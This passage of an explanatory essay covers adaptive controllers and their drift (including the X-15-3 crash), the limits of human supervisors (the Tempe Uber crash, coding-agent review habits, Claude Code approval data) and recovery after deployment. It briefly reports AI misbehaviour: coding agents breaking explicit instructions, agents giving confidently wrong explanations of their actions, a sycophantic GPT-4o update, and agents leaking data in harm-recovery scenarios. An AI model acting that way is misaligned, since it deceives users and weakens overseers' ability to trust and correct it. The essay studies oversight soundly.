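in the notation engineers use for systems that respond over time. The first fraction is the simple system the designer had in mind. The second is a fast, well-damped lag that the designer left out. The controller had two adjustable settings, one multiplying the command and one multiplying the measured output. If both settings had stayed constant, the system would have remained stable until the size of the second, the feedback gain, reached about 17. It started at 0.65.

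| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Unstable after a slower drift |

At 16.1 radians a second, the simple system and the unmodelled lag together delay the output by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error instead of reducing it. A designer can avoid this in the first run by keeping such frequencies out of the commands. The last two runs are more worrying because nobody chooses the disturbances. In the fourth, the feedback gain kept growing and the system became unstable within ten minutes. An operator watching only the output would have had little warning, because it seemed to settle into a small, regular error.

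The cause is the same as in the drone. These controllers multiply the error by another measured signal and add up the result over time. If a disturbance puts the same frequency into both signals, the product is

sin(ωt) · sin(ωt + φ) = ½ cos φ − ½ cos(2ωt + φ).

The first term is constant and the second averages to zero, so the settings drift steadily. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long, but a persistent disturbance of any size eventually causes instability. Filtering the measurements didn't solve the problem.

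The researchers chose a large command in the first run so that instability would appear in a reasonable time. Pure sine waves are simpler than most real disturbances, but they argue that any disturbance concentrated around one frequency, such as the common electrical hum from the mains, has the same effect.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström attributed the drift to a lack of information. When the command is constant, many combinations of the two settings give the same output, and a disturbance can push the controller freely along this line. When the command varies at a suitable frequency, only one combination fits. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), researchers responded to criticism of the early methods with a large effort to make adaptation robust.

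### The loss of the X-15-3

An adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal accident. The X-15, an American rocket aircraft, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. It flew from dense air, where a small movement of its control surfaces had a large effect, to the edge of space, where the same movement had almost none. Two of the three aircraft used gains the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

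*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) explains how the MH-96, the X-15-3's self-adjusting controller, worked. The MH-96 filtered its own output to pick out oscillations at around half a cycle a second, the first sign of instability. It lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two X-15s or higher, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. Engineers could also develop the controller quickly, because they didn't have to work out a gain for every combination of speed and altitude.

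*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the probe before it was installed. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of two control dampers, while ground control kept telling him he was on track.

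The aircraft had meanwhile begun to turn sideways. At 10:34:01, Adams reported that he was in a spin. He came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

Adams's main display could show two different quantities on the same instrument, and he seems to have confused them. He had also apparently forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, and it was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. Barshi and colleagues conclude that its oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

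Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. That doesn't establish that the X-15-3, which had the adaptive controller, was more dangerous than the other two X-15s. Even if the accident had been equally likely on each of the 199 flights, there was about one chance in three that it would happen to the X-15-3.

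### The reanalysis

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and entered a spin, and the MH-96's gain oscillated, much as in 1967. Unlike Adams, the simulated pilot could not recover from the spin.

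They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It uses fixed gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight and adds a limited adaptive correction. It also ignores errors caused by a control surface reaching its limit, since adapting to them would only command more movement from a surface that can't move further. After the same failure, the right surface could produce the effect of only 6 degrees of movement instead of 30, yet the aircraft completed its flight almost as well as before.

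Dydek and colleagues' simulation doesn't support their broad claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. The 80 per cent loss is one fault that could have led to the crash, whereas Barshi and colleagues describe an intermittent electrical disturbance, misleading instruments and mistakes on the ground. The new controller also measures more quantities than the MH-96 and has a better fixed part. Without a run using only the fixed part, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

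### Three repairs and their costs

Engineers now usually add at least one safeguard to prevent drift. A dead zone stops adaptation when the measured error is small. In the drone, the gain could stay constant whenever the measured tilt is below 0.05 degrees, five times the typical sensor error, so noise alone would almost never raise it. However, the controller stops improving while a small tilt remains, and the designer needs to know how large the disturbances will be. If a steady wind tips the drone at 2 degrees a second, the gain has to reach 3 + 2/0.05 = 43 to bring the tilt inside the dead zone, but the drone becomes unstable at a gain of 29.5.

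A bound stops the gain at a maximum, such as 20. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, prove that a smooth version of this bound can keep an adaptive controller stable despite unmodelled lags, provided the system's own behaviour is linear and doesn't change with time and the controller can measure its full state. But the designer has to know that 20 is high enough for every likely value of *a* and low enough for the delay. A designer who knows that could fix the gain at 20 instead. The adaptive version still starts with a lower gain, so it reacts less to sensor noise at first, but on a long flight the noise will push its gain up to 20.

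Leakage makes the gain decay over time:

dk/dt = gx² − mk.

With m = 0.01, noise alone can hold the gain at only about 0.16, so noise no longer makes it drift endlessly. However, the gain now falls below 3 during calm flight, the drone begins to tip, and the resulting error pushes the gain back up. Even without noise, the drone ends up with a permanent tilt of √(ma/g), or about 0.04 degrees, which a fixed gain of 8 would remove entirely.

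Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty weight works in a similar way. Observed harm raises the weight, and every step lowers it slightly. The weight can still drift if the harm detector makes mistakes. With a target harm rate of 5 per cent, false alarms on 6 per cent of steps and their adjustment size of 0.1, the weight rises by an average of 0.001 a step. In the earlier example, where the maximum useful weight was 0.8, the system would always choose its cautious default after about 800 steps, even if it never caused harm. This is safer than an aircraft going into a spin, but the system would no longer be useful.

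### Learning about a system while keeping it steady

A controller that works well removes the evidence it needs to learn from. This matters most in indirect adaptive control, where the controller first estimates the system's properties and then calculates its settings from them. The drone's controller adjusts its gain without estimating *a*, so it is a direct adaptive controller.

Suppose an indirect controller estimates *a* from how fast the tilt changes, and each measurement of that rate has an error of 0.1 degrees a second. The error in *a* is the measurement error divided by the tilt. At a tilt of 0.1 degrees, a single reading gives *a* to within about 1, and averaging 100 readings reduces the error to 0.1. At a tilt of 0.01 degrees, the same accuracy takes 10,000 readings. When the drone is perfectly level, the readings give no information about *a*.

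The controller can learn faster by deliberately tilting the drone a little, which engineers call probing. According to *Adaptive Control*, Feldbaum treated control and learning as a single problem in 1965, under the name dual control. Each action affects the current error and provides information that may improve later actions, so the best controller accepts some error now to reduce later errors. Calculating that balance exactly is impractical for most systems, because the controller has to consider everything it might learn from each possible action.

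Probing also has to avoid the frequencies at which the model is wrong. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the inputs that destabilised their controller would have counted as good probes by the usual measure. Probing at low frequencies can help, but they warn that it may protect against only extremely small model errors or disturbances.

In his commentary, Åström suggests the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The controller monitors whether its measurements contain enough information to learn from. If they don't, it either adds a small probing signal or stops adapting.

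Whether a self-adjusting controller is better than a fixed one depends on who would be harmed by the tests it uses to learn. A self-driving car can learn how slippery a road is by braking gently when nobody is behind it. It could also learn which puddles splash by driving through them fast, but that would soak pedestrians.

### Choosing between them

Fixed controllers are much easier to verify than adaptive ones. Engineers calculate a gain margin, the factor by which the gain could increase before the system becomes unstable, and a phase margin, the extra lag it could tolerate. The drone's fixed gain of 8 has a gain margin of about 3.7 when a = 3. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) explains that these tools don't apply while an adaptive controller is changing its settings. They apply again once the settings stop changing, but the changes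 happen during demanding manoeuvres, when an aircraft is most likely to meet large disturbances. The paper calculates substitute margins numerically and describes the lack of such guarantees as the main practical obstacle to adaptive flight control at the time.

NASA has since built an adaptive layer that supplements the fixed flight controller of its Space Launch System rocket. According to VanZwieten (2017), the layer made the rocket much more robust in test cases without reducing performance under the conditions the fixed controller was designed for. Pilots also tested the software on more than 100 trajectories in an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the heavier rocket's slower response. These flights are better evidence than simulation alone, although an aircraft can't reproduce every unmodelled effect of the rocket.

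Software can adapt in separate steps instead of continuously. In the Seaquest calculation by Cao and colleagues, described earlier, a single repair session recovered most of the score that unrepaired programs lost, if a general monitor triggered it. Each correction takes longer to arrive this way, but an operator can test a repaired program before putting it back into service, which isn't possible with a gain that changes during flight.

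| | A fixed controller does better when | An adaptive controller does better when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of uncertainty | One setting works for the whole likely range | The range is too wide for any single setting, as it was for the X-15 |
| Speed of change | Changes are sudden but stay within the stated range | Changes are slow but eventually large, such as wear or loss of fuel |
| Cost of a mistake | Even one large error would be disastrous | Small errors are cheap and reversible, or a tested backup can take over |
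| Ease of verification | Engineers must prove the safety margins before use | Engineers can limit the settings and test the system at those limits and during adaptation |

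## How well human supervisors catch and stop errors

When conditions go beyond what an automatic controller can handle, the usual backup is a person. That person can approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

| | What the supervisor must notice | What they must understand | What they must do | Time available |
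| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | Anything harmful in the proposal | What would happen if the system went ahead | Accept, change or refuse it | As long as the system can wait |
| Watching, with power to interrupt | The moment when a normal run starts to go wrong | What the system is doing and what it will do next | Stop it or take over | Until the harm occurs, which may be seconds |
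| Reviewing afterwards | A mistake in finished work | What the system did and what now depends on it | Correct or reverse it | Until somebody relies on the work |

A person who approves each action can prevent even harm that happens instantly, such as an email going to the wrong customer. But the system has to wait for an answer, which a coding agent can do and a car on a motorway can't. The supervisor also has to predict the harm. Someone who has never thought about a car splashing pedestrians will let it continue at 50 km/h, just as its designer did.

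A person supervising the car can see the puddle and the pedestrian but has very little time to act. At 50 km/h, the car reaches a puddle 40 metres away in 2.9 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the puddle, realise that the car isn't going to slow down, and brake.

Someone who reviews a system's work afterward has far more time than someone supervising it as it runs, and can see what happened, but by then the side effect has already occurred. Reviewing works best when people can undo the system's work, or when nothing takes effect until the reviewer accepts it.

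### Why automation makes the backup's job harder

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, as Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. The remaining tasks are mostly handling rare, confusing emergencies and checking that the automation works.

Automation also erodes the skill operators need in those emergencies. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when she has to take over. She may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last adjustment. She also needs more skill than usual then, because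 something has probably already gone wrong.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over within seconds has no time for this. The first people to supervise automated plants could draw on years of manual work, but she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

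The automatic part is also difficult to check. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more measurements, the person can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing, then return control to the pilot when the aircraft is almost out of control. Similarly, the output of the drifting adaptive controller in the experiments by Rohrs and colleagues looked steady until shortly before it became unstable.

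Bainbridge drew on a small number of studies and did not test the argument as a whole, but it has lasted well. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the problems persisted. The argument is strongest for people who must take over quickly. Reviewers with more time can look things up, although lost skill matters for them too.

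### Vigilance and over-reliance

Bainbridge claimed that a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The claim goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours. They missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half hour. They still noticed some, so Bainbridge went too far in calling the task impossible. But a supervisor whose attention lapses is a poor defence against a rare failure. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

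Supervisors can also stop paying attention because the system seems reliable. The slides for a conference talk, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), distinguish two forms of over-reliance. In automation complacency, the operator starts to assume the system is infallible and stops monitoring it. In automation bias, the operator trusts the system so much that they ignore other information, including what they can see for themselves.

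In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that it is hard to train operators to stay vigilant, because the longer a reliable system runs without incident, the more reason they have to relax. They therefore recommend that, except in special circumstances, algorithms be used for high-stakes decisions only when they are significantly better than a person at the task.

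Suppose people working alone make mistakes in 5 per cent of cases and a machine makes them in 6 per cent. If a supervisor catches 80 per cent of the machine's mistakes, as the designer expects, the final error rate is 1.2 per cent. If the supervisor has become complacent and catches only 20 per cent, the rate is 4.8 per cent, hardly better than without the machine. With a machine that makes mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, the same complacent supervisor leaves an error rate of 0.8 per cent.

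This rule is sensible for errors that somebody counts, but it protects less against side effects that don't show up in the measured performance, such as the puddle car's splashing.

### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have studied handovers most closely in cars that drive themselves until they need help. Take-over time runs from the car's request for help, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

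People may be able to respond faster than the slowest results suggest. In the study with the longest average response time, drivers had a 60-second countdown. Across the experiments that compared long and short warnings, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to respond when the warning was longer. They can use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their position.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the causes of delay. Its baseline is an urgent, audible request to a driver who is looking at something else but has free hands and no other traffic to consider.

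| Situation | Predicted average take-over time |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2.15 seconds |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| The request has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| The driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| The request also uses vibration | 1.80 seconds |

Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They were mostly practising how to respond to a request, which is different from noticing a fault without an alert, so the improvement does not necessarily contradict the claim that over-reliance resists training.

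These averages probably understate how long drivers would take to respond on the road. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and the averages left out participants who never responded. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers. If one driver in 1,000 responds too late and a fleet makes 10,000 requests a day, about ten responses a day will be too late.

Some of the experiments found that drivers who responded in a hurry braked or steered dangerously hard. The 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues measured only response time. It cited an earlier review of eleven studies for the finding that more warning time improves drivers' performance, though a later systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), credits that finding to the 2019 analysis itself. The earlier review judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.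 Another review cited by Zhang and colleagues considered ten seconds adequate.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

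The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system could handle. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

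A car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. If an alarm had sounded at first detection and the operator had taken the average 2.72 seconds to respond, she would have started braking after 55 metres. On a dry road she could have stopped in roughly another 29 metres, well before reaching the pedestrian. But the system had not identified the object as a pedestrian, and sounding an alarm for every unidentified object would cause many false alarms.

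The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of an Uber test car's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and doing too little to prevent complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had switched to a single operator per car.

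The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half hour. The phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip, so the operator's attention had not simply faded after a long watch. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The car was on its second lap of an established test route, where constant attention can easily seem unnecessary.

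### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers usually have more time than drivers and can often undo mistakes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent began. They listed actions it must not take, such as deleting certain files, and divided large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. They also worked out a plan with the agent and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves.

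The developers rarely watched agents at work. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Some developers instead relied on clues such as an unusually long run. Interrupting an agent didn't always help. One developer found that an agent didn't recover once it had gone off course, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. Reviewing took extra effort because they had to understand code they hadn't written. One spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

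Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she hadn't known a month earlier.

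The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. One developer let agents run freely on prototypes, while another read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Checking only the plan seems riskiest, because over a third of the complaints Tang and colleagues collected were about agents that broke explicit instructions. Tests give better evidence, but only about problems someone thought to test for. The last shortcut removes supervision where the developer is least able to spot a mistake.

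Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so practice may have changed since. The study doesn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and warns that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove this, because if one request in 100 is harmful, a user who accepts 93 in 100 could be refusing all the harmful ones or none of them.

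Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when it matters.

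The Decoder played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 per cent of experienced users' turns still pass without an interruption. Suppose each turn includes three requests for permission. Over 100 turns, a user who reviews every request, accepts 93 per cent of them and interrupts five turns would intervene 26 times, 21 of them refusals. An experienced user who has switched off approvals would intervene nine times. Many of the refusals may be trivial, but the four extra interruptions don't replace them one for one.

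People's reasons for interrupting Claude also don't establish how well they catch errors. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons specifically concerns preventing harm to other people. On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where supervision is harder and mistakes may be less obvious.

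Some evidence suggests that interventions have become better timed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. However, better models could explain both changes. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data show that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but not that they catch as many errors. Researchers could test this by comparing the two strategies on work containing a known number of mistakes.

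### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose an agent works for T seconds, then waits while a supervisor spends r seconds reviewing what it did. The supervisor can review other agents' work in the meantime, so the largest number that one person can keep busy is

N = 1 + T/r.

Researchers who study teams of robots call this number fan-out. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasts about 45 seconds, which gives the following limits:

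| Review time per turn | Agents per supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| 90 seconds | 1.5 |
| 45 seconds | 2 |
| 15 seconds | 4 |
| 5 seconds | 10 |

If each agent works in 45-second turns, a supervisor who wants to run ten agents has five seconds for each review and no breaks. If the supervisor also needs ten seconds to remember what each agent was doing, a 15-second review takes 25 seconds and the limit falls from four agents to 2.8. Longer turns raise the limit only if review time grows more slowly than the turns do. With 45-minute turns that each take 15 minutes to review, the limit is still four.

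Supervising even one agent can also require many reviews. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to later usage research by Anthropic. If each turn takes 45 seconds of work and 15 seconds of review, that is 1,200 reviews a week.

The supervisor could oversee more agents by reviewing only some of the turns. If each review takes 90 seconds and the supervisor reviews one turn in ten, review time averages nine seconds per turn and the limit rises from 1.5 agents to six. But if the supervisor picks turns at random, 90 per cent of the harmful ones go unreviewed. A monitor that selects suspicious turns for review would do better if it detected the harm, but it may not flag an effect that nobody predicted.

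### Article 14 and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supervisors must be able to:

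- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-safety law, so Article 14 wouldn't directly cover the puddle car. It also wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent unless somebody used it for a high-risk purpose.

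These duties do not apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the supervision expected of them. Requiring it anyway can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can point to the human supervisor instead of showing that the system is fit for use. The supervisor may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed supervision works, then submit both to public review.

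In 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had relied on the human operator, rather than an automatic system, to brake in an emergency. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

One reply is that the EU AI Act doesn't rely on supervisors alone. It has separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and robustness, so a provider can't excuse a faulty system by assigning someone to supervise it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but if over-reliance resists training, making supervisors aware of it is unlikely to be enough. Dhanorkar and colleagues make a related criticism, that such rules assume oversight is feasible without examining what it involves in practice.

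Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in less friction, but the 1,200 reviews a week give its argument some support. Its proposal needs a test of whether people intervene successfully, because otherwise a system could meet the standard with a stop button that nobody presses in time.

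The best reply to Green is that a person can recognise a harm that nobody predicted, without a rule that mentions it. Even a supervisor who misses most problems may therefore catch some that no other safeguard would. This is a good reason to add human supervisors to other safeguards, but not to remove automatic braking because a person is present. It is also compatible with Green's demand for evidence, which regulators could adopt by requiring providers to measure how many errors their supervisors catch.

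### Designs that improve supervision

If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response should be automatic. Bainbridge adds that if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. After the Tempe crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

For slower failures, designers can give people more time and better warnings. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect hazards further ahead and a ban on handheld devices where a driver might have to take over urgently. Their results also support using sound or vibration rather than a purely visual warning, which a distracted driver can miss.

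Practice can preserve the skills that automation erodes. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or using a simulator where manual control is impractical. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so the training should teach general ways to diagnose and contain problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

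Planting errors could keep supervisors alert and show how many problems they catch. Bainbridge warns that making the computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, but they tell the screener immediately afterwards so that the screener doesn't blame the machine. A company could test its code reviewers in a similar way, as long as the planted mistakes never reached a working product.

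Supervisors of software agents could be asked to approve only actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of actions on its developer service appear irreversible. A supervisor would then see about eight requests per 1,000 actions and could consider each one carefully. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classifications, and an action that looks reversible can have a permanent effect elsewhere. For example, restoring a deleted customer record doesn't recall the cancellation letter that the deletion triggered.

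Agents can also ask for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as many questions on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. These questions direct people's attention to where the agent is uncertain, but they don't help when the agent is confidently wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that this happens about 10 per cent of the time when an agent explains why it did something.

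## Stopping, undoing and repairing after deployment

Correcting a side effect that a supervisor, a monitor or a complaint has revealed usually takes six steps: stop or restrict the system, undo the harm, find the cause, repair it, test the repair for new side effects and restore service. The puddle car's operator might keep the fleet off wet streets, pay for a pedestrian's dry cleaning, trace the splashing to the missing penalty and add it. The operator would then check that the cars don't brake too hard for puddles, and return them to wet streets a few at a time.

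The steps can overlap or change order. If an agent has published a password, the owner should change it before finding out why. Restarting a machine too early can erase the records that would explain the fault, so engineers copy them first if they have time.

### Stopping can do harm too

In December 2025, a fire cut the power in part of San Francisco, and driverless taxis stalled at traffic lights that had gone out. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, the taxis blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. Waymo had to shut down its service and retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Stopping at a dark junction is reasonable for one car, but dozens of stopped cars blocked roads that emergency crews needed.

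Stopping a software agent halfway through a job can also leave things worse than finishing or never starting. An agent might move customer records between databases by deleting each record from the old one and then writing it to the new one. If the operator stops it between the two actions, the record is gone. Programmers guard against this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. But a transaction can't include an email to a customer, because nobody can cancel it once it has arrived.

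Restricting the system is often better than stopping it. If 5 per cent of streets account for 90 per cent of the splashes, closing those streets to the fleet prevents most of the harm and keeps most of the service. After an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, the company removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix.

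A restriction works only if the operator knows where the harm happens. HeadTopics reports that Waymo's taxis entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2026, although the company had restricted motorway driving after earlier trouble at construction zones.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback returns a deployed system to a saved earlier version, but it doesn't reverse the effects the system has already had on the world. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it restored the previous model within about a day, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the update's advice.

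The old software may also no longer work with the data and systems around it. If the company has changed the format of its customer records since the update, the earlier version may misread them. Restoring it may also reopen a security hole that the update closed. A rollback helps only if an update introduced the side effect. The puddle car has splashed people since its first day on the road, so it has no harmless version to restore.

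If nobody can reverse an action, the operator has to look for another that makes up for it. A refund makes up for a wrong payment fairly well. Changing a password makes the leaked one useless, but no later action can make people forget a leaked medical diagnosis.

### Agents that undo their own damage

Choosing how to clean up requires judgement, and an operator may want a computer agent to do it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well agents can do this and what people want from them.

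They treat recovery as a planning problem. The agent starts in a harmful state and has to reach a safe one, and a reward R(τ) measures how good people would consider the path τ that it takes. The best policy π* is

π* = argmax E[R(τ)], provided that τ ends in a safe state.

There are usually several ways to repair a side effect. If an agent has installed malicious software, it could disconnect the machine from the network, remove the software, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. Wiping the disk is the most thorough option, but it takes the longest and may destroy the user's work.

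The researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which a computer agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. To find out what people value in a plan, they asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices. They drew up eight criteria from 40 of these comparisons: comprehensiveness, focus on the core problem, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoiding new harms, communication and respect for the user's choices.

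A larger group of 230 people then scored 1,130 pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from returning. They gave more weight to communication and the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support, and to speed when an agent was directing city traffic.

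People often disagreed about the same pair. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's κ of 0.15. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce agreement on half the pairs, a κ of 0.15 means two people agreed on only 57.5 per cent of them. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to real disagreement about values, but careless ratings or two nearly equal plans would give the same result.

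The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of a private one. A good recovery deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to finish.

The study compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic version just tried to fix the problem. The other two first wrote ten plans, then carried out the one judged best. A general language model chose the plan in one version, using the eight criteria, and a small model trained on the 1,130 human choices chose it in the other.

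People watched pairs of recoveries and chose the better one. The researchers converted these choices into chess-style ratings, in which a lead of D points means winning a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons.

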